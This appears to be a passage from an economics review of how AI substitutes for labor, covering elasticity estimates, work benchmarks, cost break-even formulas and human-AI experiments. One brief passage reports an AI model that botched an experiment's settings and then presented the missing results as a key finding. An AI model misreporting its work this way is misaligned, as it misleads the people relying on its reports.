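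The elasticity σ between computer vision and labor, which follows from these costs, starts above 1 and later falls below 1. Task models suggest that this happens because σ exceeds the across-task elasticity only while cheaper AI takes over new tasks, and firms eventually run out of tasks worth automating.

As computing gets cheaper, labor's share of income falls and later recovers. An early estimate of σ above 1 would therefore not mean that labor's share will keep falling, and a low σ measured late in the process would not rule out a high σ earlier.

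These projections are sensitive to the details of the model. An earlier abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, projects an increase in output of about 18% by 2075, compared with about 7% in the March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale*. σ changes in the same direction in both versions, as does labor's share.

The pattern less clearly applies to general-purpose AI. A language model can often do a new task from written instructions, without the customer having to train it. The developer pays most of the fixed cost and spreads it over millions of users, so small firms could switch almost as early as large ones. Language models may also learn the remaining tasks, which could keep σ above 1 for longer.

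### When AI does only part of a task

In the simplest task models, either AI or a person does the whole task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm instead chooses how accurate to make a vision system and leaves the rest of the task to people. Its labor-substitution ratio is the share of human working time that the system saves at a given level of accuracy.

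To calculate the ratio, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. A worker who sorts parts into eight equally common types starts with an entropy of 3. Suppose an AI system suggests the type and is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven types. The remaining entropy is then 0.75. If working time is proportional to entropy, the system saves 75% of the worker's time.

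Each further gain in accuracy saves less time and costs more. Training a model with more data and computing power improves it predictably, but with strongly diminishing returns. The table continues the example, assuming that the error rate halves each time the firm spends ten times as much on training.

| Accuracy | Human time saved | Training cost, relative to 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1 |
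| 99% | 96% | about 2,100 times |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | about 4.4 million times |

Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves less than 4% of the worker's original time and multiplies the cost by another 2,100. Most firms would stop well before that and keep someone to handle the doubtful cases. The last points of accuracy cost the most wherever returns diminish like this, though the real numbers vary by task.

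Partial automation also makes the elasticity of substitution within a task finite, whereas task models usually assume it is infinite. This is because when computing gets cheaper, the firm buys somewhat more accuracy and uses somewhat less labor.

Li and colleagues apply the method to 420 vision tasks in 263 US occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurate the work must be. If each firm develops its own system, it pays to automate about 11% of the labor cost of these tasks, mostly through partial automation. If one provider serves every firm that has the same task, the worthwhile share rises sharply, and the systems that firms adopt usually do most of the task.

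Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their calculation supports this if the technology stays fixed. But a better general model can raise accuracy on many tasks at once without each firm paying for the improvement, so the argument is strongest for specialized tasks that need very high accuracy and that few firms perform.

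### Generative AI use across countries

Katz and Jung (2026), in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, measure actual use of generative AI by counting visits to the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity in 67 countries, and relate these visits to output, employment and capital. Their model is a two-level CES function. The first level combines two groups of workers, such as those with only primary education and those with more, and the second combines all labor with physical capital.

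In the function, AI makes workers more productive. If V is the number of visits, each worker in a group counts as e^(δV) workers, where δ measures how much AI helps that group. AI has no price in this model, and firms do not choose between AI and people. The estimates of σ therefore describe other pairs of inputs.

Katz and Jung, grouping workers by education, estimate that σ between labor and physical capital was 0.63 before the release of ChatGPT and 0.58 afterwards. They interpret the fall as a sign that AI has made labor and capital more complementary, but the change is well within the margin of error. They also find that AI made nearly all groups of workers more productive, with no clear change in how easily one group can replace another.

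The size of the productivity effect is uncertain. The CES model implies that generative AI raised the average country's GDP by only 0.008% between late 2022 and mid-2025. In a separate test, Katz and Jung compare countries before and after website visits pass a certain number per person, and find that output per worker rises by 2.5% to 5.7%, several hundred times as much. The measure of AI use may explain part of the gap. The CES model uses each country's total visits, so in the model the same use per person raises productivity more in a large country than in a small one. Website visits also include private use and leave out AI that companies build into their own software, which could replace people without any website visits.

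## Tests of AI on whole paid tasks

Several tests now directly examine whether AI can finish a piece of work that someone would pay for, which data on chip purchases and website visits cannot show. Researchers give an AI system the instructions and files for a professional job and check whether the result meets a professional standard. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, the top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Such scores measure capability and, combined with costs, indicate when a buyer would save money by trying AI first. They are not estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

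### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the test. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. They cost $143,991 in total and $600 on average, but half cost $200 or less. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project.

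Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The AI receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

This is a demanding standard, because the freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. A client might accept something worse for a tenth of the price, so the automation rate could understate how much work clients would give to AI. On the other hand, the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. It leaves out tutoring and project management, which involve dealing with other people, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser.

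In the first round, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate would be more informative now that many projects pass. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

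### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best system in October 2025, an AI agent called Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects. Across all systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

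By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the first published score, 16.1%. That earlier score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 untested projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

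Better test conditions over the same period account for some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the first systems had one hour per project and little useful software. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized its drafts. The spending limit per project had by then also risen from $30 on the earlier leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

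But better conditions can't explain most of the rise in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first systems and still scored below 4%. In the July round, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, about half Fable 5's score, though with a lower spending limit.

The largest jump came in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 240 projects, chance could plausibly move a score near 41% by about 6 points in either direction, far less than the new model's lead over the other three.

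Fairly steady progress on the parts of a project can produce a late jump like this in the share of projects completed. Suppose a project has ten requirements and the client rejects the work if it misses any of them, as in the O-ring models. An AI with an independent 69% chance of meeting each requirement completes about 2% of projects. At 83% it completes 16%, and at 92% it completes 43%.

The top score's rapid growth must also slow down. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) calculates that the score has doubled roughly every three months and warns against projecting this pace forward. From 41.3%, it can double only once more before it approaches 100%.

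### GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of office work, with 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. The AI's score usually counts ties as well as wins.

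The best model scored 47.6% in the first results, according to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Human graders agree with one another only about 70% of the time, so many individual verdicts could have gone the other way. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. According to the podcast, the rate of catastrophic errors is 2.7%.

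Newer models often lack a comparable score. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other, so its rankings do not measure how models compare with people.

The ranking can also reflect how much work a model does on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap at which the lower-rated model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra used 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

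*APEX-Agents* (2026), from the AI training company Mercor, tests AI on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The AI has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files. Another AI model checks its answer against a list of required facts. The best model passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt in January 2026. By September, the top scores in two of the three fields were 67.3% and 55.7%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.

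Extra attempts helped Fable 5 only modestly. In June, it passed between 41% and 48% of tasks on a single attempt, depending on the field. Over four attempts, it solved 246 of the 480 tasks, or 51%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed all four times, so paying for the extra attempts would not have fixed them.

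| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Past freelance work | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for AI |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Three trained evaluators | Experts in the occupation | AI model with a checklist |
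| Pass mark | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's work | Better than or tied with the professional's work | Meets the checklist on one attempt |
| First top score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
| Newest top score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 67.3% and 55.7% in two fields (September 2026) |

In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so the share of paid work that AI could do depended heavily on the choice of tasks and the pass mark. Comparing one test's scores over time is more informative than comparing scores from different tests.

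### Longer tasks are not always harder

Researchers often summarize an AI's abilities with a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a person. To calculate the time horizon, they record the AI's success on tasks of different lengths, fit a curve and find the length at which success falls to 50%. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

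On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human would need for the job increased. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. APEX-Agents fits this pattern, since it has the shortest tasks of the three tests but not the easiest.

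A time horizon can still be useful within one field, such as programming. But in mixed freelance work, a client cannot use a project's length to predict whether AI will succeed, and we should not expect AI to take over short jobs first and then gradually move to longer ones.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

In all three tests, the AI receives one set of instructions and submits one set of results. Real clients often realize what they want when they see a draft, and then change the instructions. Brand and Burnham note that the tests omit these exchanges, along with the company policies and strategy that employees must consider. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide exactly the files the AI needs. This is fairly realistic for freelance work, which usually comes with little background, but less so for an office job.

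Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. In the task model's terms, high scores show that AI can do more of the tasks in a job, but the tests provide little evidence about the bottleneck tasks that the rest of the job depends on.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's employees. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

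An AI can do individual steps well and still fail at the whole task. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only the calculations and the writing could easily have missed the error.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for employees. The contrast with 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that context and judgment still matter a great deal, but 11 tasks at one research organization can't establish how much. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do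 tends to make the test understate AI's abilities.

### When trying AI first pays

A pass rate becomes an economic quantity once it is combined with prices. Suppose a client lets AI attempt a project, checks the result and hires a person only if the AI fails. Let s be the success rate, H the person's price, c the cost of the AI attempt and k the cost of checking. The client's expected cost is

c + k + (1 − s)H.

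Hiring a person straight away costs H, so trying AI first is cheaper when

s × H > c + k.

The table gives the break-even cost. If an AI attempt and the check on it together cost more than this, the client would do better to hire a person from the start.

| Top score on the Remote Labor Index | Break-even, $600 project | Break-even, $200 project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $15 | $5 |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | $95 | $32 |
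| 41.3% (November 2026) | $248 | $83 |

At the 16.1% first published for July, the break-even cost on a $600 project would be $97. Either figure is below Fable 5's spending limit of $150, so attempts that used the whole budget would have lost money on average. At 41.3%, a $150 attempt on a $600 project makes money on average if checking costs less than $98. It still loses money on a $200 project, the median in the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise think that many tasks are not worth enough to justify the price of Fable 5.2.

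Attempts are quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of 13 per year. At that rate, a $150 attempt would cost about $12 a year later. The estimate comes from tests of math, science and games, so costs may fall at a different rate for freelance work. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also found a steep fall on a broader set of tests, where GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

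If attempts become that cheap, checking the work could cost more than producing it. The index's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, which would cost about $4 at the freelancers' average rate of about $21 an hour. Clients would probably take longer because, unlike the evaluators, they wouldn't have a professional's finished version for comparison.

The table assumes that the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but Manus did better on cheap ones. It passed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720, only 1.2% of their total value. That averages about $7 for each of its 240 attempts, so its break-even cost was about half the $15 in the table. Newer models may do better on expensive projects, since their success rate no longer falls as projects get longer.

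The calculation also assumes that checking is reliable. Suppose the client wrongly accepts a share f of the failed work, and each mistake costs D in total. The condition becomes

s × H − (1 − s) × f × (D − H) > c + k.

If f is 10% and D is $3,000, the break-even cost on a $600 project with a 41.3% success rate falls from $248 to $107. With a 15.8% success rate, the break-even cost is negative, so trying AI first would lose money even if the attempt and the check were free.

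A client who relies on AI to check the work could realistically accept 10% of failed projects (an f of 10%). The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so it must have accepted at least 12% of the projects that people failed. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but a checker who opened its 3D model would have found it crude and misshapen.

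The formula's other assumptions can make AI look better or worse than it is. A failed attempt may cause a missed deadline, which the formula ignores. But a person may be able to repair the AI's draft for less than the price of starting over, and experiments on people working with AI examine this possibility. Clients may also learn which projects suit AI. If an attempt and its check cost $100 and AI succeeds on 41.3% of $600 projects, trying AI on every project saves an average of $148 per project. The average across all projects would rise to $207 if the client could tell in advance which ones AI would complete successfully and used it only on those.

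The index's own measure of savings compares the price of hiring a person with the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt. It records zero savings for projects on which every AI fails. Clients would still have to pay for those failed attempts and for checking them, so the measure overstates what they would save by trying AI first.

### Why a pass rate is not an elasticity

A test measures what AI can do under fixed conditions, not how buyers respond when its relative price changes. Suppose every project costs $600 when a human does it, and AI succeeds on 41.3% of them. Trying AI first then saves money if an attempt and its check cost less than $248 (41.3% of $600). If that cost falls from $250 to $245, clients start trying AI on every project, and its share of completed projects jumps from zero to 41%. If the cost falls from $150 to $75 instead, AI's share stays at 41%, because clients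 were already trying it on every project. The same pass rate is therefore compatible with a very large elasticity of substitution (σ) and with an elasticity of zero.

In practice, project prices vary, so the response is more gradual. Suppose prices follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same mean and median as in the index, and the success rate is 41.3% at every price. When the cost of trying AI falls from $150 to $75, trying it first saves money on 53% of projects, up from 34%, and AI completes 22% of all projects, up from 14%. Counted in projects, σ is about 0.75, which would make AI and human labor gross complements, even though AI fully replaces a person in every project it completes.

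A higher pass rate, unlike a lower price, mainly changes the weights a and b in the CES function. So if AI work had surged after the top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, that alone would not have shown that σ was high.

Test organizers could narrow the gap by publishing the cost of every attempt, including failed ones, and the price of the human work. They could also time how long clients take to check a result without a professional's version to compare it with, and record what happens when clients accept faulty work. These data would show for which projects trying AI first saves money. Estimating σ would also require observing how clients' choices change when the price of AI changes but the quality of its work stays the same.

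## Experiments that compare AI, people and the two together

The tests in the previous section did not account for clients who pay a person to repair an AI's flawed draft. Experiments that put people and AI on the same work can measure how much the person adds, and the results so far vary widely. Experts rescued about a fifth of the simple freelance jobs that AI agents had failed, but people who directed an AI in designing computer games made worse games than AI did on its own.

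### What the person adds to the AI

In the ideal experiment, researchers give the same task to a person alone, to AI alone and to both together, and record quality and cost each time. Suppose they do this with contract review and get these results.

| | Risky clauses found | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | $60 |
| AI alone | 90% | $3 |
| Both together | 92% | $33 |

The first and last rows show that AI makes lawyers better and cheaper, but a firm deciding whether to keep the lawyer also has to compare the last row with AI alone. The lawyer adds just 2 percentage points to the share of clauses AI finds alone, at a cost of $30. Unless each point is worth at least $15 to the firm, it will use AI alone. If the two together found 99% of the clauses, the lawyer would add 9 points at about $3.30 each, and many firms would keep the lawyer.

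The key measure is therefore how much better a person and AI perform together than the AI does alone. If the gain is near zero, AI can replace the person in that task, and if it is large, the two complement each other. "Complement" is used loosely here, because results at one set of prices cannot show whether AI and labor are gross complements.

Most experiments compare people working with and without AI, but don't test AI alone. In *Better Together* (2025), for instance, some recruiters saw an AI's report on each candidate's interview as well as the résumé, and others saw only the résumé. That comparison can show how much the AI helps recruiters, but not whether recruiters with AI do better than the AI would alone. The table shows which comparisons the main experiments include.

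| Work | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading medical images | yes | yes | yes |
| Computer games | no | yes | yes |
| Simple freelance jobs | only as past work | yes | yes |
| Job interviews | yes | yes, but people decide whom to hire | no |
| Advertisements | no, only pairs of people | no | yes |
| Software development | yes | no | yes |

### From radiology to computer games

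The radiology experiment, which Agarwal and co-authors first published in 2023, compares AI alone, radiologists alone and the two together. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yet seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, because they misjudged how much weight to give the AI. A typical radiologist using the AI was therefore probably less accurate than the AI alone. The association suggests that training could correct this, so the result partly reflects how radiologists used the advice, not only what they knew.

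A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors covered 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, according to *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), but on average the combination did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Results were more favorable for tasks that involved creating something than for those that involved making a decision, which suggested that people would keep adding value in creative work.

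*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people working with AI to AI alone in a market for computer games. Two groups, 296 online participants and 180 creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, improved simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. They had three rounds and tried out the game after each. In the AI-only arm, a second model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and never saw the result.

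Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the basic version it came from. They offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for the first group's games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. The gap was smaller for professionals' games, which a separate set of buyers valued 0.16 standard deviations below AI-designed ones. The best human-designed games did not beat the best AI-designed ones either.

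In this experiment, involving a person made the games worse. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that AI did better because it had more ideas. Its instructions averaged 235 words, compared with a total of 89 per game from professionals and 60 from amateurs. The experiment shows that people were worse than AI at directing the coding agent. It doesn't show whether they could improve the AI's finished design, because no participant had the chance to try, though that is probably how a game studio would combine the two.

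Ben Thompson expects people to keep paying for what other people make and do, and the same market offers some evidence on this. Buyers who did not know who had designed a game valued AI's games 6.8 cents more than people's. When a label revealed the designer, the difference was 6.0 cents, a change well within the margin of error. This is a fair test for cheap products from strangers, but a weak one for teachers or musicians. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far the result extends to markets with stars, such as music and books, and think that familiarity between buyer and producer might matter more than a label.

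### When an expert's feedback helps

In *UpBench*, Upwork researchers Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 322 simple jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Expert freelancers checked each result against a list of requirements. When an agent failed, it could try once more using the expert's comments.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Second attempts that succeeded |
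|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The experts added 11 to 14 percentage points. Upwork, which earns money from freelancers' work, advertised this as an improvement of up to 70%, a relative gain that is large because GPT-5 started from a low completion rate. The gain also depended on the kind of work. Claude's completion rate rose from 64% to 93% in data science, though on only 14 jobs, and from 21% to 27% in administrative support.

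Several features of the design raise the expert's measured contribution. Only failed jobs got a second attempt, so an expert could not spoil good work, as the radiologists apparently did. The expert's comments identified the requirements the agent had missed, and the agent then passed or failed on those same requirements. As People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out and the researchers acknowledge, no agent got a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may come from simply trying again.

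Whether the feedback is worth buying depends on how much of the expert's time it takes. Experts spent an average of 20 minutes per review, according to VentureBeat. If 23.3% of second attempts succeed, each extra completed job takes about 86 minutes of review. At $21 an hour, the average rate in the Remote Labor Index, that review costs about $30. For the other two models, it costs $37 to $39. Feedback would pay for itself on a $200 job but not on a $20 one.

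Yi and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for any two ways of doing a job. If one costs c₁ and succeeds with probability s₁, and the other costs c₂ and succeeds with the higher probability s₂, the more expensive one is worthwhile when the value of a successful job exceeds

(c₂ − c₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁).

In the simulation, AI alone is best for the cheapest jobs, AI with an expert is best for jobs in the middle, and a person alone is best for the most valuable jobs, where a failure costs more than hiring the person. As AI improves, fewer jobs fail, so experts could lose most of the work of repairing failed jobs even if each repair were still worth paying for.

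Nearly all the jobs cost less than $500, and Upwork says that such simple work makes up less than 6% of the value of its business. The agents also had no web access. These figures come from basic 2025 agents doing easy work, so they are weak evidence of how much an expert adds to a 2026 agent on hard work.

### AI interviewers in real hiring

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

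Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The study's 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports 18% more job starts and 17% more applicants who were still employed after 30 days. The two increases are almost equal, so new employees stayed at about the same rate whether the AI or a human had interviewed them. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers to the AI's consistency. It covered the same topics in every interview, whereas human interviewers differ in what they ask. It also adapted to applicants' answers and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

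This is strong evidence that AI can replace people in conducting interviews, but weaker evidence about how much labor the firm saves, because some of the work moved to reviewing the interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Suppose an interview takes 20 minutes and the review 5. Removing the interview would save 80% of the recruiter's time if the review still took 5 minutes, but 60% if it took 10. Because recruiters made every decision, the experiment also can't show whether their judgment improved on what an AI would have decided.

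### AI as a colleague

Ju and Aral tested whether AI can take the place of a human partner. They assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements for 40 minutes, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat, write text and choose images. People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner.

A two-person team still produced about a third more ads in total, but it used twice as much labor. If two people produce twice as much as one, the AI did about half of a second person's work, though the experiment didn't test this assumption because nobody worked alone. Readers rated the human-AI teams' text 0.33 points higher than the two-person teams' on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.13 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The agent used GPT-4o,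 a model from 2024, and newer models may not have the same weakness with images.

The best-known software trials come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the first half of 2025, it followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract quoted by Willison. In a follow-up that began that August, returning developers finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster.

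Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the follow-up unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expected the largest benefit were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Becker and colleagues believe that the true speedup was larger in early 2026 than the year before.

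METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, avoids the problem by comparing two models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, or about 45% less human time. The comparison does not show how much Fable 5 would have achieved without a human.

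In some occupations, it may soon be impossible to find people who will work without AI for an experiment. Researchers could still measure the value a person adds to AI by comparing the results of people using AI with those of AI alone.

### What managers say and what people do

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, used a vignette experiment to study how managers choose between AI and a new employee. In a vignette experiment, researchers vary one detail of an imaginary situation and ask respondents what they would do. Managers at 1,435 German firms imagined a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. About half imagined standardized work, such as maintaining data, and the rest imagined work that required judgment and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

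When work was complex rather than standardized, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale from an average of about 3.2. They also attached more importance to human review, by 0.15 points from an already high 4.3. Before reading the scenario, 31% of managers who needed entry-level staff said they expected AI to reduce that hiring over the next two years, and 5.5% expected an increase. For experienced staff, the figures were 25% and 10%.

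These are stated intentions, and managers lost no money by answering carelessly. The questionnaire also gave no price or quality for the AI, so each manager had to imagine both. A reluctant manager may think AI handles complex work too badly to use at any price, or may only be waiting for it to get cheaper. The 0.54-point difference is more credible than the average of 3.2, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise both groups' answers and largely cancel out when they are compared.

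Where researchers can compare predictions with outcomes, the predictions have been poor. Professional recruiters failed to predict that AI interviews would lead to better results. Conlon and Schwardmann paid game designers for accurate forecasts, but amateurs still expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents. Both groups reversed their forecasts as soon as they read the AI's design idea. In research that Stuff (2025) describes, buyers' stated preference for human-made work did not reliably predict what they would pay. Managers' answers may also change once they have tried AI on complex work, and payroll records are better evidence of what they do.

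### Fixed tasks and volunteer firms

Most of these trials last minutes or hours and keep the job as it was before AI, whereas firms can reorganize the work. METR distinguishes gains on tasks people already did, gains on tasks they take up because of AI, and gains in the value of their work. Suppose an analyst never made a certain kind of chart because it took ten hours and was not worth that much time, and AI cuts the time to one hour. A trial on the analyst's old tasks would show no gain, while a trial on the charts would show a tenfold gain. The gain in value lies in between, since a chart that was not worth ten hours of work may be worth only two.

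Firms also decide whether researchers can study them. According to the economic association's summary, published research will understate displacement if companies that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data. Experiments that rely on companies volunteering could have the same bias.

The results also become outdated quickly, especially those for AI working alone. But better models do not necessarily make people less useful right away. In the Upwork study, the model that performed best alone also made the best use of feedback, with the highest share of successful second attempts. Repeating an old experiment with a new model would show whether the person's contribution is shrinking, and it would cost much less than the original because the task and instructions already exist.

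### An experiment that would measure σ

Like the tests in the previous section, these experiments do not measure σ, because none varies the price of AI. A suitable experiment would give comparable firms the same model and the same amount of work, charge each firm a randomly chosen price for the AI, and record how much AI and how many hours of labor each used.

For example, suppose labor costs $30 an hour and every firm has to review the same number of contracts to the same standard.

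| Price per unit of AI | AI used | Labor used | AI per hour of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 units | 50 hours | 2 |
| $2 | 200 units | 40 hours | 5 |

Halving the price of AI multiplies the ratio of AI to labor by 2.5, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln(2.5) ÷ ln(2), or about 1.3. Because the prices are set at random, they are unrelated to how useful AI is to a particular firm, which removes the identification problem that affects estimates from historical data.

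No published experiment appears to have had people choose between AI and human labor at different prices. The closest is the computer-game market, where a random price determined whether a buyer got the game, but that price was for a finished game rather than for the labor to make one.

AI companies could run such an experiment by offering random discounts to business customers. They would also need the customers' records of hours worked, including time spent checking the AI's output, because a customer could use more AI without its staff working less. A trial confined to one task would estimate the within-task elasticity. Estimating σ for a whole firm would require discounts that last long enough for the firm to reassign work and change its staffing.

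## Records of how AI is used at work

The companies that run AI models keep records of what people choose to use them for in ordinary jobs, whereas in the experiments of the previous section researchers chose the work and decided who could use AI. Users of Anthropic's Claude chat app handed over the whole task in about half of their conversations in 2025, and that share had changed little by February 2026. The larger change is the growing use of agents, which people give longer jobs and direct less closely. These records are weak evidence about substitution because they don't show how long the task would have taken without AI or who would have done it.

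### How companies sort conversations

AI models do most of the sorting of these records. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Claude answers fixed questions about each anonymized transcript, such as how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded (Anthropic, January 2026). The index also matches each request to a task typical of some occupation.

It then separates delegation (which Anthropic calls automation) from collaboration (augmentation). In delegation, the user hands over a task with one instruction, sometimes followed by small corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. In collaboration, the user learns something, works through the task with Claude or asks for comments on a draft.

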